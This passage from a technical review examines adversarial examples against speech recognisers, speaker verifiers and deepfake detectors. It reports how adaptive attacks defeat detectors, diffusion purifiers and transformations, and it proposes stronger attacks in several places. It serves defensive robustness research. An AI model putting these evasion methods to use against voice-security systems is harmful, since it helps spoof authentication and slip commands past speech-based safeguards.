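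Hussain and colleagues tested quantisation to 6 bits, down-sampling to 6 kHz, filters that weaken low and high frequencies, and two methods that rebuild speech from a compact description. One reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram with 80 bands and estimates a new waveform from it. The other, linear predictive coding (LPC), models each sample as a weighted sum of the previous 20, which approximates the resonances of the vocal tract, and then passes random noise through the resulting filter to produce new speech.

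All five versions of the detector worked well against attackers who ignored it. They correctly classified at least 98.5% of recordings in a test with Carlini and Wagner's attack, and at least 95% with the examples that Qin and colleagues optimised for many rooms. Accuracy was only 83% to 92% against a universal perturbation, which garbles the original words instead of replacing them with a different phrase.

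The adaptive attack asks for the same wrong transcript with and without the transformation. It minimises

loss(x + δ, target) + loss(g(x + δ), target)

while keeping every sample of δ within a limit. Whenever both transcripts match the target exactly, the attack lowers the limit by 20% and continues. The table gives the results on DeepSpeech. Half of the test recordings were adversarial, so a detector that accepts everything scores 50%.

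| Transformation | Initial limit (16-bit steps) | Average peak change | Peak relative to speech | Accuracy, unaware attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 99.5% | 50% |
| Quantisation | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 98.5% | 50% |
| Down-sampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 100% | 50% |
| Mel spectrogram | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 100% | 95.5% |
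| Mel spectrogram | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 100% | 84% |
| Mel spectrogram | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 100% | 50% |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 100% | 86% |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 100% | 72.5% |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 100% | 50% |

The attacker needed only 1.2 dB more distortion to defeat filtering, 8.6 dB more to defeat quantisation and 12.6 dB more to defeat down-sampling. Defeating the mel and LPC versions took about 30 dB more, which makes the perturbation easy to hear.

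Below that level, however, both still missed some adversarial recordings. At a limit of 1,000, the mel version missed about 32% and LPC about 55%, although some of the recordings they missed did not produce the exact target phrase. These rates are inferred from accuracy, since both had accepted every ordinary recording in the earlier test.

Whether the attack beat LPC depended on the quality of the gradient. When Hussain and colleagues used the identity function in place of LPC to compute the gradient, the attack failed and the detector caught every example, even with the distortion limit raised to 16,000 amplitude steps, about half of full scale. That result alone would have made LPC look unbreakable, but the attack succeeded with about an eighth of that distortion once they wrote a differentiable version of LPC.

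The remaining figures may also be too high. The attack lowered its limit only after two exact matches, although the detector tolerates differences of up to about a third of the characters. Hussain and colleagues also did not test any limits between 1,000 and 4,000. Against quantisation, the attack made its examples more consistent than ordinary speech, with an AUC of 0.11, which is more than evasion required.

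### The temporal-dependency check

An earlier detector, described in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018), leaves the recording unchanged. It transcribes the first part on its own and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. In one adversarial example, the whole recording produced "hey google" but its first half produced "he is". The first half of an ordinary sentence kept every word except its last, which changed from "rats" to "raps".

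With the cut at the halfway point, the AUC was 0.94 on Common Voice and 0.93 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Yang and colleagues did not apply the check to one-second commands, which are too short to have much temporal structure.

Yang and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector. Altering only the first part of the recording worked 2% of the time, and attacking the two parts separately before joining them failed. Optimizing a joint loss for the whole recording and its first part did better, lowering the detector's AUC to 0.61 when attacker and defender both cut the recording at the halfway point. The AUC returned to 0.96 when the defender cut at two thirds. They concluded that placing the cut at random made the detector robust.

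*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) argues that the attacks were at fault because they often failed even with no limit on distortion. An attacker who can add unlimited distortion must eventually succeed, if only by drowning out the original speech.

The new attack used nearly the same joint loss, applied simultaneously at a quarter, half and three quarters of the recording. It steered the first part's transcript towards the beginning of the target phrase rather than the beginning of the current full transcript, because the full transcript is still wrong during the optimisation and matching it would have made the two goals conflict. Every example produced the target phrase and passed the detector, even with a random cut. The median peak change rose by 1 dB, from 41 to 46 integer steps.

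Researchers still use the check as a baseline. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues measured AUCs between 0.81 and 0.96 for the check against attackers unaware of it. A detector can still score this well against such attackers years after an adaptive attack has defeated it.

### Dompteur: making attacks audible

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, accept that some attacks will succeed and try to make them noticeable. They added two filters to the speech recogniser Kaldi. One computes the masking thresholds that attackers use to hide perturbations and deletes any part of the spectrum less than Φ (phi) decibels above its threshold. At a Φ of 0, it removes only what people shouldn't be able to hear, while higher values also remove audible sound. The other filter keeps frequencies between 200 and 7,000 Hz. The researchers then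 retrained Kaldi on filtered speech so that it could not learn to depend on the deleted sounds.

The word error rate on ordinary speech was 5.90% for unmodified Kaldi, 6.10% with a Φ of 0 and 7.83% with a Φ of 14. The adaptive attack followed the gradient through both filters, with no limit on the perturbation. It tried four step sizes on each of 50 recordings and kept the quietest successful example. The segmental SNR in the table is the average SNR of 16-millisecond segments, calculated only from successful examples.

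| System and attack | Successful attacks | Average segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Kaldi, ordinary attack | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Unmodified Kaldi, attack hidden by masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

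Eisenhofer and colleagues report that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise. That figure compares the hidden attack on Kaldi with the attack at a Φ of 12, where only two examples succeeded. At a Φ of 0, which removes only inaudible sounds, the attacker needed 5.3 dB more noise than in the hidden attack and 2.4 dB more than in the ordinary one. When the attacker started from music instead of speech, a Φ of 0 required no more noise than the ordinary attack. Most of the protection therefore comes from deleting sounds that people can hear.

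The attack found no adversarial examples at a Φ of 14, but some may still exist. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that an unlimited attacker can replace the recording with the spoken command, which the system would probably transcribe correctly.

The reason may be the gradient, which the attack sets to zero wherever the filter deletes sound. The gradient then gives no indication that a louder sound would pass the threshold. A higher Φ deletes more sound, so the gradient is zero in more places. At a Φ of 9, the attack succeeded 4 times with the smallest step size and 23 times with the largest, which fits this explanation because large steps are more likely to cross a threshold by chance. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the threshold might find quieter examples.

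In a listening test, 355 people rated clips against the clean original on a scale from 0 to 100. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that examples made for Dompteur were significantly more noticeable than those made for Kaldi. Their main statistical test is weaker than it appears, because it also included the clean original and a deliberately degraded version, whose ratings would differ anyway. Still, at a Φ of 12, the perturbation had far more energy than the speech, so a listener would be unlikely to miss it.

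### Catching an attack and raising its cost

A detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. A detector that wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary recordings would block 10,000 commands a day on a service that receives a million. The detection rate also depends on how much distortion the attacker may add, because an attacker who can add unlimited distortion can evade any of these detectors.

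The distortion needed for evasion is therefore a more informative measure, but it is only an upper bound. A better attack can lower it, as happened with *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023), which flags recordings where the recogniser's output probabilities show unusual uncertainty. Its average AUC was 0.99 against Carlini and Wagner's attack. An adaptive attack that also penalised unusual uncertainty made the simplest version of the detector no better than guessing, but its examples were very noisy, with segmental SNR falling from 20.6 to −12.1 dB on a German recogniser.

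Another detector compared each recording's transcripts before and after noise filtering, and most versions of it classified more than 90% of recordings correctly. However, the attack was not designed to account for that filter, and WaveGuard's filters also worked well until an attack accounted for them.

Pizarro and colleagues attacked DistriBlock again in 2026, on German recognisers of the same general type. The segmental SNR was about 15 dB, roughly 27 dB higher than in the earlier attack, so the adversarial noise was much quieter relative to the speech. Part of the difference may come from less complete evasion of the detector and a different measure of uncertainty.

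Their own detector, PVP, runs the recogniser at three numerical precisions and flags recordings whose transcripts disagree. They also combined PVP with DistriBlock in two ways. The adaptive attack on PVP averages the loss over the three precisions. All the adaptive attacks made the recogniser output the exact target phrases. The ranges cover three versions of the recogniser.

| Detector | AUC, unaware attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Segmental SNR, adaptive attack |
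|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.47 to 0.48 | 17.4 to 18.8 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.68 to 0.70 | 14.5 to 15.3 dB |
| PVP score plus uncertainty | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.63 to 0.64 | 8.4 to 10.1 dB |
| Uncertainty at all three precisions | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.47 to 0.53 | −0.5 to 3.6 dB |

The unaware attack had a segmental SNR of 19 to 20 dB, so evading PVP alone lowered the SNR by only 1 to 2.4 dB. Measuring uncertainty at all three precisions increased that drop to between 16 and 20 dB, but detected none of the adaptive attacks. The other combination still detected some, though the attacks on it added less noise, so neither detection rate nor SNR is enough on its own to rank the two. The adaptive attacks also ran for a quarter as many iterations as the unaware one, so longer runs might produce quieter adversarial examples.

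In speaker verification, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a similar consistency check as the state of the art. It compares the speaker score before and after a purifier cleans the recording. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) tested such a check against unaware PGD, but its adaptive attacks targeted only the purifiers. With one purifier in place, those attacks raised the equal error rate to 53.3%, but the same recordings gave only 1.2% when fed directly to the verifier. A detector would probably catch such a large change in score, so an attacker would need a joint objective here too.

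Other recent detectors weakened when attackers adapted to them:

- Chen, Wang and colleagues detect attacks on audio-language models from the model's attention, which determines how strongly it weighs each part of its input. An attacker who manipulated attention less escaped detection 31% of the time, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.
- *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) presents a smartphone detector for voice scams. White-box perturbations of up to 0.001 got about 30% of spoofed recordings accepted, and larger ones nearly all.

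A measure of distortion also has to match what people hear, and distortion matters only if somebody is listening. An automated telephone service may have no listener. The feature attack by Liao and colleagues resynthesises the speech, so SNR would greatly overstate how noticeable the attack is, and measuring its audible distortion requires a listening test. When they used WaveGuard to clean recordings instead of rejecting them, Whisper-small's word error rate was 15.47% under PGD but 57.03% under the feature attack.

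## Does cleaning the audio with a diffusion model remove the attack or only hide the gradient?

A purifier cleans every recording with a generative model before the classifier receives it, so nobody has to retrain the classifier or decide which recordings to reject. Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, which learns to create realistic sound by removing random noise in small steps. The purifier adds noise to the incoming recording and then uses the model to remove it, ideally along with any adversarial perturbation. Published results are much better than those for filters and codecs, but the process can mask the gradient because it is random and runs a network several times.

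### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model defines a series of noise levels. Step n shrinks the recording slightly and adds noise with a variance of β_n (beta). A single formula gives the result of the first n steps:

x_n = √ᾱ_n · x + √(1 − ᾱ_n) · z

Here z is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and ᾱ_n is the product of (1 − β_i) over those steps. To undo a step, a network e estimates the noise in x_n, and the purifier subtracts part of the estimate:

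x_(n−1) = (x_n − β_n · e(x_n, n) / √(1 − ᾱ_n)) / √(1 − β_n) + a little fresh noise

Wu and colleagues' audio purifier, AudioPure, uses the waveform diffusion model DiffWave. The model has 200 steps, but AudioPure normally adds and removes only three steps of noise. If the noise variance per step, β, rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, as in a spectrogram model they trained for comparison, three steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024. That is 12 times the common perturbation budget of 0.002.

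Even noise this loud doesn't drown out the perturbation. In the earlier linear model with 16,000 weights, a perturbation aligned with the gradient changed the score by 0.32, while this noise would typically change it by about 0.03. The noise may help more by filling the quiet bands that attacks on log-mel features exploit. In the earlier four-sample frame, it would raise the quiet bin's amplitude from 0.01 to about 0.05, which would reduce the largest possible increase in log power within the budget from 1.17 to about 0.30. This benefit disappears if the denoiser makes the band quiet again but leaves the perturbation.

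Wu and colleagues prove that each noising step brings the distribution of adversarial recordings closer to that of clean ones. The proof doesn't establish how close they are after three steps, and the noise also obscures the speech. The table gives accuracy on spoken digits under ten-step PGD. The noise levels are based on the schedule above.

| Steps | Noise level | ε = 0.002 | ε = 0.004 | ε = 0.008 | ε = 0.016 |
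|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.010 | 94% | 76% | 27% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.017 | 90% | 89% | 70% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.024 | 89% | 86% | 85% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.039 | 84% | 83% | 84% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.074 | 67% | 66% | 68% | 63% |

One diffusion step works best at the smallest perturbation budget but is useless at the largest. With ten steps, accuracy hardly depends on the budget, which suggests most errors come from the purifier damaging the speech. The defender has to choose the number of steps without knowing how large the perturbation will be.

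### AudioPure's results on spoken digits

The main tests used recordings of the digits zero to nine and a network that classifies their mel spectrograms. The attack's changes to the audio were again limited to 0.002 in L-infinity and 0.253 in L2. Wu and colleagues compared AudioPure with adversarial training and with a version of AudioPure that cleans the mel spectrogram instead of the waveform.

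| Defence | No attack | L-infinity, 10 steps | L-infinity, 100 steps | L2, 100 steps | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 86% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure, waveform | 97% | 89% | 84% | 84% | 86% |
| AudioPure, spectrogram | 99% | 92% | 71% | 49% | – |

AudioPure loses three points of accuracy on unaltered recordings and leads adversarial training by 13 points under the longest L-infinity attack. It leads by 19 points under the L2 attack, partly because the adversarial training used only L-infinity examples.

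The spectrogram version does better than the waveform version under ten L-infinity steps but falls to 49% under 100 L2 steps. Wu and colleagues suggest that a spectrogram contains too little information for the model to restore the sound well. But the spectrogram version is more accurate on unaltered recordings, so poor restoration does not fully explain the drop. The attack may have had a more accurate gradient through the spectrogram model.

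Accuracy also varied with the classifier and the data. Under 70 steps of PGD, AudioPure kept between 79% and 85% accuracy with four spectrogram classifiers and 70% with a raw-waveform network. On a different dataset of four keywords, its accuracy was 91% without an attack and 61% under only ten steps of PGD. Using AudioPure with three diffusion steps also increased the time to process a one-second recording on a graphics card from a tenth of a second to about a second.

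A denoiser that adds no noise did far worse than AudioPure. Wu and colleagues trained Conv-TasNet, a network for separating sounds, to remove adversarial perturbations from recordings. With this denoiser, the classifier was 98% accurate without an attack but only 1% accurate under 70 steps of adaptive PGD. Further training on examples made against the denoiser and classifier together raised accuracy under attack to 41%. Learning to remove known perturbations is therefore not enough, but the comparison doesn't show whether AudioPure's advantage comes from its noise, its denoiser or a poor gradient.

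### How the adjoint method computes the gradient

DiffPure, the 2022 image defence that AudioPure adapts, runs about 100 steps, so ordinary backpropagation through it takes too much memory. Its developers therefore computed gradients with the adjoint method, and Wu and colleagues did the same for audio.

The adjoint method treats the reverse steps as a continuous process described by a differential equation. It stores the final output and the random numbers, then solves a related equation in the opposite direction. This reconstructs the earlier states and carries the gradient back through them, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. Multiplying the result by √ᾱ_n then carries the gradient through the initial noising.

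The reconstruction is exact only if the steps are infinitely small. Suppose a step reduces a value by a tenth, from 1 to 0.9. To reverse the step, the method uses only the 0.9, so it adds back a tenth of 0.9 and gets 0.99 instead of 1. If the step halves the value, it adds back half of 0.5 and gets 0.75. The method then evaluates the network's derivatives at these wrong values.

AudioPure's steps are large in this sense. On the schedule above, its three reverse steps remove about half, two thirds and all of the noise still present, apart from the fresh noise they add. To reconstruct the state before the last step, the adjoint method has to rely on the network's estimate of the noise in a nearly clean recording, which could be quite wrong. Wu and colleagues matched the continuous equation to DiffWave's actual steps, partly to make the gradient more accurate, but this doesn't remove the reconstruction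 error.

### Re-tests of DiffPure on images

Lee and Kim (2023) point out in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that the adjoint method's accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They replaced the adjoint method with ordinary backpropagation through a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer steps. The attack uses the surrogate's gradient to create examples but tests them on the real purifier. This gradient only approximates the real purifier's, but it contains no reconstruction error.

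On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy against PGD with the adjoint gradient, but only 46.84% with the surrogate gradient. Both attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels, and both averaged over the purifier's random draws. Since the type of attack was the same, most of the difference probably comes from the gradient.

Backpropagation was also a stronger attack than BPDA, which left DiffPure with 81.45% accuracy. GDMP, another diffusion defence, had 75.59% accuracy under BPDA but only 24.06% under the surrogate attack. A defence called SODEF appeared to raise a classifier's accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76% when the attack used the adjoint method. With the full gradient, accuracy with SODEF was 49.28%, so the defence had made the classifier less robust.

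Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, also avoided the surrogate's approximation by computing the full gradient through the actual purifier. To do this, they recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them all. Their attack took 200 PGD steps and averaged over 20 random draws at each step. The table lists their results for DiffPure, which classified about 90% of unaltered images correctly.

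| Attack on DiffPure | Gradient | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Identity function in place of the purifier | 81.40% |
| Original evaluation | Adjoint method | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim's method | Surrogate process | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues' method | Full gradient | 45.83% |

Doubling the number of draws or steps made almost no further difference. The original evaluation also used a different set of attacks, so the adjoint method may not account for the whole drop from 71.29% to 45.83%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used full gradients and averaging, but measured 55.96%, which is about ten points higher than 45.83% but still well below the original 71.29%.

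About 46% is still far above zero, so DiffPure gives some protection against this kind of attack. But Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) report in *DiffBreak* that an evaluation that purifies each example only once can miss another weakness. If the purifier draws new noise every time, an attacker can submit the same example repeatedly. An example that fools the system on one draw in five has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues report that diffusion purification collapses once an evaluation accounts for randomness and resubmission.

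Their low-frequency attack is even stronger, but it limits the change by a measure of visual similarity instead of the usual norm. In *TARO* (2026), it reduced accuracy to 0.0% for both a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser in tests on 64 images, though a newer purifier held up better.

### What the re-tests imply for AudioPure

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a re-test of AudioPure on spoken digits with exact gradients. The 84% is therefore an upper bound on its robust accuracy under the stated budget, and the true value is unknown. There is no reason to expect AudioPure to lose the same 25 points as DiffPure, which would leave it at 59%, because the data and purifier are different and it uses about 3 steps instead of 100.

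A re-test would be much easier than it was for DiffPure. The three reverse steps take only three passes through DiffWave for a one-second recording, so the attacker could backpropagate through them directly. The attacker would still need to average the gradient over the random draws, but would not need the adjoint method or a surrogate.

Using few denoising steps doesn't by itself make a purifier weak. Li and colleagues tested DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise while denoising. With the same amount of starting noise, they measured 41.41% robust accuracy for one step and 41.21% for 100. Adding little noise is riskier. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that image purifiers with short noising processes are vulnerable, partly because their gradients are easier to compute.

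Some of Wu and colleagues' checks suggest that their gradient was useful. Accuracy stopped falling after about 70 PGD steps, and averaging over more random draws barely changed it. With five purification steps, raising the attack budget lowered accuracy to 42% at 0.03 and 0% at 0.05. However, averaging removes only random errors, and taking more steps doesn't correct a wrong gradient. An attack with a poor gradient can also succeed if the budget is large enough.

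The FAKEBOB result is a reason to doubt that the adjoint gradient was accurate. On the adversarially trained network, FAKEBOB left 92% accuracy, 21 points more than PGD did with exact gradients. On AudioPure it left 86%, only two points more than PGD did with the adjoint gradient, even though added noise usually hinders FAKEBOB. The gap would probably have been larger if the adjoint gradient had been accurate. The comparison is only suggestive, because FAKEBOB was allowed up to 200 rounds of 200 score samples and the two defences respond differently to noise.

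### Added noise with and without the denoiser

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (July 2026) is the closest thing to a re-test. It ran AudioPure's published model in front of ECAPA-TDNN, a common speaker network, and separated the effect of the noise from that of the denoiser. The attack was 50 steps of MI-FGSM, a variant of PGD that adds momentum from earlier gradients, with an L-infinity budget of 30, or about 0.0009 if the unit is one 16-bit step.

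When the attacker was unaware of the purifier, almost all of the purifier's benefit came from the added noise. The attack raised the equal error rate from 1.25% to 69.35%. One step of noising and denoising lowered it to 3.85%, and noising alone lowered it to 4.05%. With three steps, the rate was 5.95% with noising alone and 7.00% with denoising as well. Shrinking the recording without adding noise had no effect.

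The study then computed gradients through the whole pipeline. It also tested a new purifier, PnP, which replaces part of the random noise with noise a network computes from the recording. In the table, PnP uses one noising step, and the last row adds a denoiser trained on this noise.

| Purifier | No attack | Unaware attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise, 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
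| AudioPure, one step | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| PnP | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| PnP and denoiser | 2.35% | 5.45% | 20.60% |

Plain noise and AudioPure perform almost equally well until the attacker adapts, and then the error with plain noise is four times as high as with AudioPure. The denoiser may remove something the attacker needs, or it may make the gradient less useful to the attacker. Plain noise can't affect the gradient this way, because adding a number to a sample has a derivative of exactly 1.

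The sound quality of the outputs makes it more plausible that AudioPure disrupts the gradient. On attacked speech, AudioPure and plain noise both gave a PESQ of 1.44, and their signal-to-distortion ratios were 12.49 dB and 12.42 dB. Whisper's word error rates were also close, at 8.64% and 8.49%. AudioPure's output was therefore about as noisy as it would have been without the denoiser. Either the denoiser removed very little, perhaps because Wu and colleagues had used the model for spoken digits and these were recordings of celebrities, or the reverse step added about as much noise as the denoiser removed.

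If the denoiser removed very little, examples that fool the verifier through plain noise should often fool it through AudioPure too. The study tested each set of adaptive examples only with the purifier it was made for and with no purifier, so we don't know whether they do. Running the plain-noise examples through AudioPure would test this with little compute and no new gradients. An error rate near 41.60% would mean that the 10.40% came mostly from masking, but a rate near 10% would not settle the question.

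The adaptive attack was stronger than BPDA because it followed gradients through the purifier, but the paper does not describe averaging over several draws per step. The 10.40% error is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could cause. The denoiser also does not always help, since adding one to PnP nearly doubled the error under attack.

### A purifier for deepfake detectors

Strong purification can also remove the subtle traces that deepfake detectors use to recognize a synthetic voice. Kayhan and Yan's October 2026 system therefore purifies a recording strongly only if it looks adversarial. The system first purifies the recording lightly and measures how far the detector's "genuine" score falls. If the drop exceeds a threshold calibrated on ordinary recordings, the system strongly purifies the original recording and scores it again. Otherwise, it uses the original score.

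The purifier is an image diffusion model retrained on spectrograms of genuine and synthetic speech. It has 1,000 noise levels, and strong purification uses level 160, 280 or 300, depending on the detector. The table gives equal error rates for the detectors AASIST and RawGAT-ST under PGD with a budget of 0.005. The adaptive attack combined BPDA and EOT and ran the whole system in the forward pass.

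| Defence | AASIST, unaware | AASIST, adaptive | RawGAT-ST, unaware | RawGAT-ST, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.92% | 64.17% | 21.04% | 23.33% |
| Quantisation | 4.08% | 16.67% | 9.16% | 20.00% |
| Band-pass filter | 8.75% | 23.33% | 11.71% | 14.17% |
| Purify everything | 9.17% | 26.67% | 9.25% | 14.17% |
| Purify if flagged | 4.25% | 25.00% | 4.33% | 13.33% |

The selective system works well against an attacker who doesn't know about it, and it keeps errors on unattacked recordings below 2% for these two detectors. Under the adaptive attack, its error on AASIST rises almost sixfold, and simple quantisation does better. The adaptive test used only 120 synthetic and 120 genuine recordings, so a single recording changes the error by 0.83 percentage points. The selective system's lead over purifying every recording amounts to two recordings on AASIST and one on RawGAT-ST.

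This adaptive attack was weak. It used BPDA with the identity function, a method that left DiffPure at 81% accuracy, compared with 46% under the full gradient. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call that approach ineffective against diffusion purifiers. The attack also took only 20 steps, with eight draws per step, and raised the undefended RawGAT-ST detector's error to only 23.33%, which makes a defence's effect hard to measure. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or draws might do more damage.

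Computing time explains the choice. A flagged recording takes about 48 seconds to process with AASIST, so 160 runs take about two hours. The 4,000 runs in Li and colleagues' attack would take more than two days per recording, not counting the time to compute gradients through the purifier.

An attacker may not need to compute gradients through the strong purification. The adaptive attack already kept about two thirds of its recordings below the threshold that triggers it, which Kayhan and Yan identify as the system's main failure. An attack could target this failure directly by raising the detector's score and penalising any drop after the light purification. It would then need gradients only through the detector and the light purification.

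An attacker can also make adversarial examples on a faster purifier and transfer them to the target. Wang and colleagues did this for images with a DDIM purifier, backpropagating through it and averaging over random draws. With a budget of 4 out of 255 levels, the examples succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against other purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion. The attack didn't use the gradients or outputs of those purifiers, although the classifier behind them was the same. Nobody appears to have tried this attack on audio purifiers.

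## What protection is left when the attacker has the exact gradient?

Filters, codecs, detectors and purifiers don't change the classifier's weights, and most of them lose much of their effect once the attack accounts for them. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing don't rely on the attacker having a poor gradient. Adversarial training changes the weights so that fewer perturbations within the budget cause an error. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, which makes it possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer.

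### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ (theta) that give the lowest average loss on the training recordings. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attack:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's.

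The best attack within a budget of 0.002 shifts the score of the linear model with 16,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01 by 0.32. If the correct label leads by 0.5 on an unaltered recording, the attack reduces that lead to 0.18. Suppose another model uses only 1,000 of the samples and has a lead of 0.3. The attack can shift its score by only 0.02, which leaves a lead of 0.28. Ordinary training would select the first model for its larger lead on unaltered recordings, while adversarial training would select the second for its larger lead under attack. The attacker can still compute the second model's gradient exactly, but following it does less damage. Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered recordings because the model it selects has a smaller lead on them.

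For a deep network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so training approximates it with an attack. The training loop in *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* has four steps:

1. Take a batch of recordings and give each one a starting perturbation within the budget of 0.002.
2. Run ten attack steps of ε/5 each, with the weights fixed.
3. Add the loss on the attacked recordings to the loss on the originals.
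4. Update the weights once to lower this sum, then continue with the next batch.

Adversarial training has to rerun the attack for every batch because the weights have changed. Ten attack steps add ten gradient computations to each weight update, so training takes roughly 11 or 12 times as long. The trained model runs as fast as one trained without the attack.

Adversarial training adds no rounding, randomness or long computation that would spoil the gradient. It can still cause masking if the training attack is too weak, as has happened with single-step training. A stronger training attack makes masking less likely, but only testing with other attacks can show whether it has occurred.

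### Results on speaker recognition

The hybrid study compared several attacks used to train a network that identifies 251 speakers from log-mel features. Feature scattering, one of these attacks, ignores the labels and pushes the network's outputs for a whole batch away from the original outputs. The hybrid attack maximises the sum of cross-entropy, the feature-scattering distance and a Carlini-Wagner margin. The table gives accuracy with a budget of 0.002 for all attacks.

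| Training attack | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps | Carlini-Wagner loss, 40 steps | Feature scattering, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 6.03% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM | 97.64% | 57.04% | 14.86% | 9.59% | 12.37% | 77.5% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 97.30% | 88.78% | 78.22% | 75.55% | 75.34% | 96.35% |
| Feature scattering, 10 steps | 96.12% | 82.85% | 60.69% | 53.19% | 32.54% | 96.47% |
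| Hybrid, 10 steps | 97.68% | 90.06% | 81.12% | 78.84% | 78.52% | 96.67% |

The network trained on feature scattering keeps 96.47% accuracy under the attack used in its training but only 32.54% with the Carlini-Wagner loss, so testing with only the training attack would have been badly misleading. PGD training is much more robust to attacks it did not use. Its accuracy falls by less than three points between 10 and 40 attack steps and stays fairly stable up to 100. The hybrid attack adds about three points to that.

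Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained AudioNet, a similar convolutional network, to recognise 251 speakers from recordings averaging about 12 seconds. They used ten-step PGD on 25,652 training recordings for 300 passes, or about 77 million attack gradients. They also trained versions with a transformation built into the network, using BPDA for quantisation and EOT for the random transformations. The attacks in the table accounted for each transformation. Carlini-Wagner had a confidence margin of 1 and no distortion limit, so the table also gives its SNR.

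| Model | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB | Kenansville | Carlini-Wagner | SNR of Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.06% | 0% | 0.35% | 0.03% | 0% | 55.9 dB |
| Adversarial training | 95.67% | 53.83% | 85.63% | 0.03% | 0% | 37.0 dB |
| With quantisation | 95.74% | 64.08% | 79.84% | 0.31% | 0.7% | 46.6 dB |
| With added noise | 95.57% | 59.22% | 94.69% | 39.80% | 9.3% | 36.2 dB |
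| With average smoothing | 93.59% | 43.12% | 83.55% | 0.03% | 0% | 35.5 dB |
| With median smoothing | 92.76% | 44.13% | 76.38% | 0.17% | 0% | 37.9 dB |
| With down-sampling | 95.32% | 44.06% | 79.91% | 0.69% | 0% | 36.2 dB |
| With feature compression | 97.81% | 85.50% | 98.08% | 39.94% | 96.0% | 29.9 dB |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings by 3.4 points and raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 0% to 53.83%. Jati and colleagues had measured 43% with the same kind of network, while the hybrid study's PGD-trained network kept about 75%. All three studies used ten-step PGD training. The results could differ because of the training settings, the front-ends or the strength of the test attacks, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate of how well the method works in general.

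Carlini-Wagner has no distortion limit, so the distortion it needed is more informative than the 0% accuracy it produced. The SNR fell by 18.9 dB, which means the perturbation needed almost nine times the amplitude. That is an improvement, but at 37 dB the perturbation is still quiet, and quieter than a typical PGD perturbation with a budget of 0.002 (about 30 dB in the hybrid study). Carlini-Wagner therefore fooled the network on every recording with less energy, on average, than PGD used to fool it on about half. This may be because Carlini-Wagner can change a few samples by more than 0.002, which the training did not cover, or because PGD missed some examples within its own budget.

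Adversarial training did not protect against Kenansville, an attack that removes weak components of the speech. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also trained on examples generated by Kenansville, but accuracy under the attack did not improve and accuracy on ordinary speech fell considerably. They suggest that the examples are too close to the decision boundary to be useful for training, and so distorted that training on them reduces accuracy on ordinary speech.

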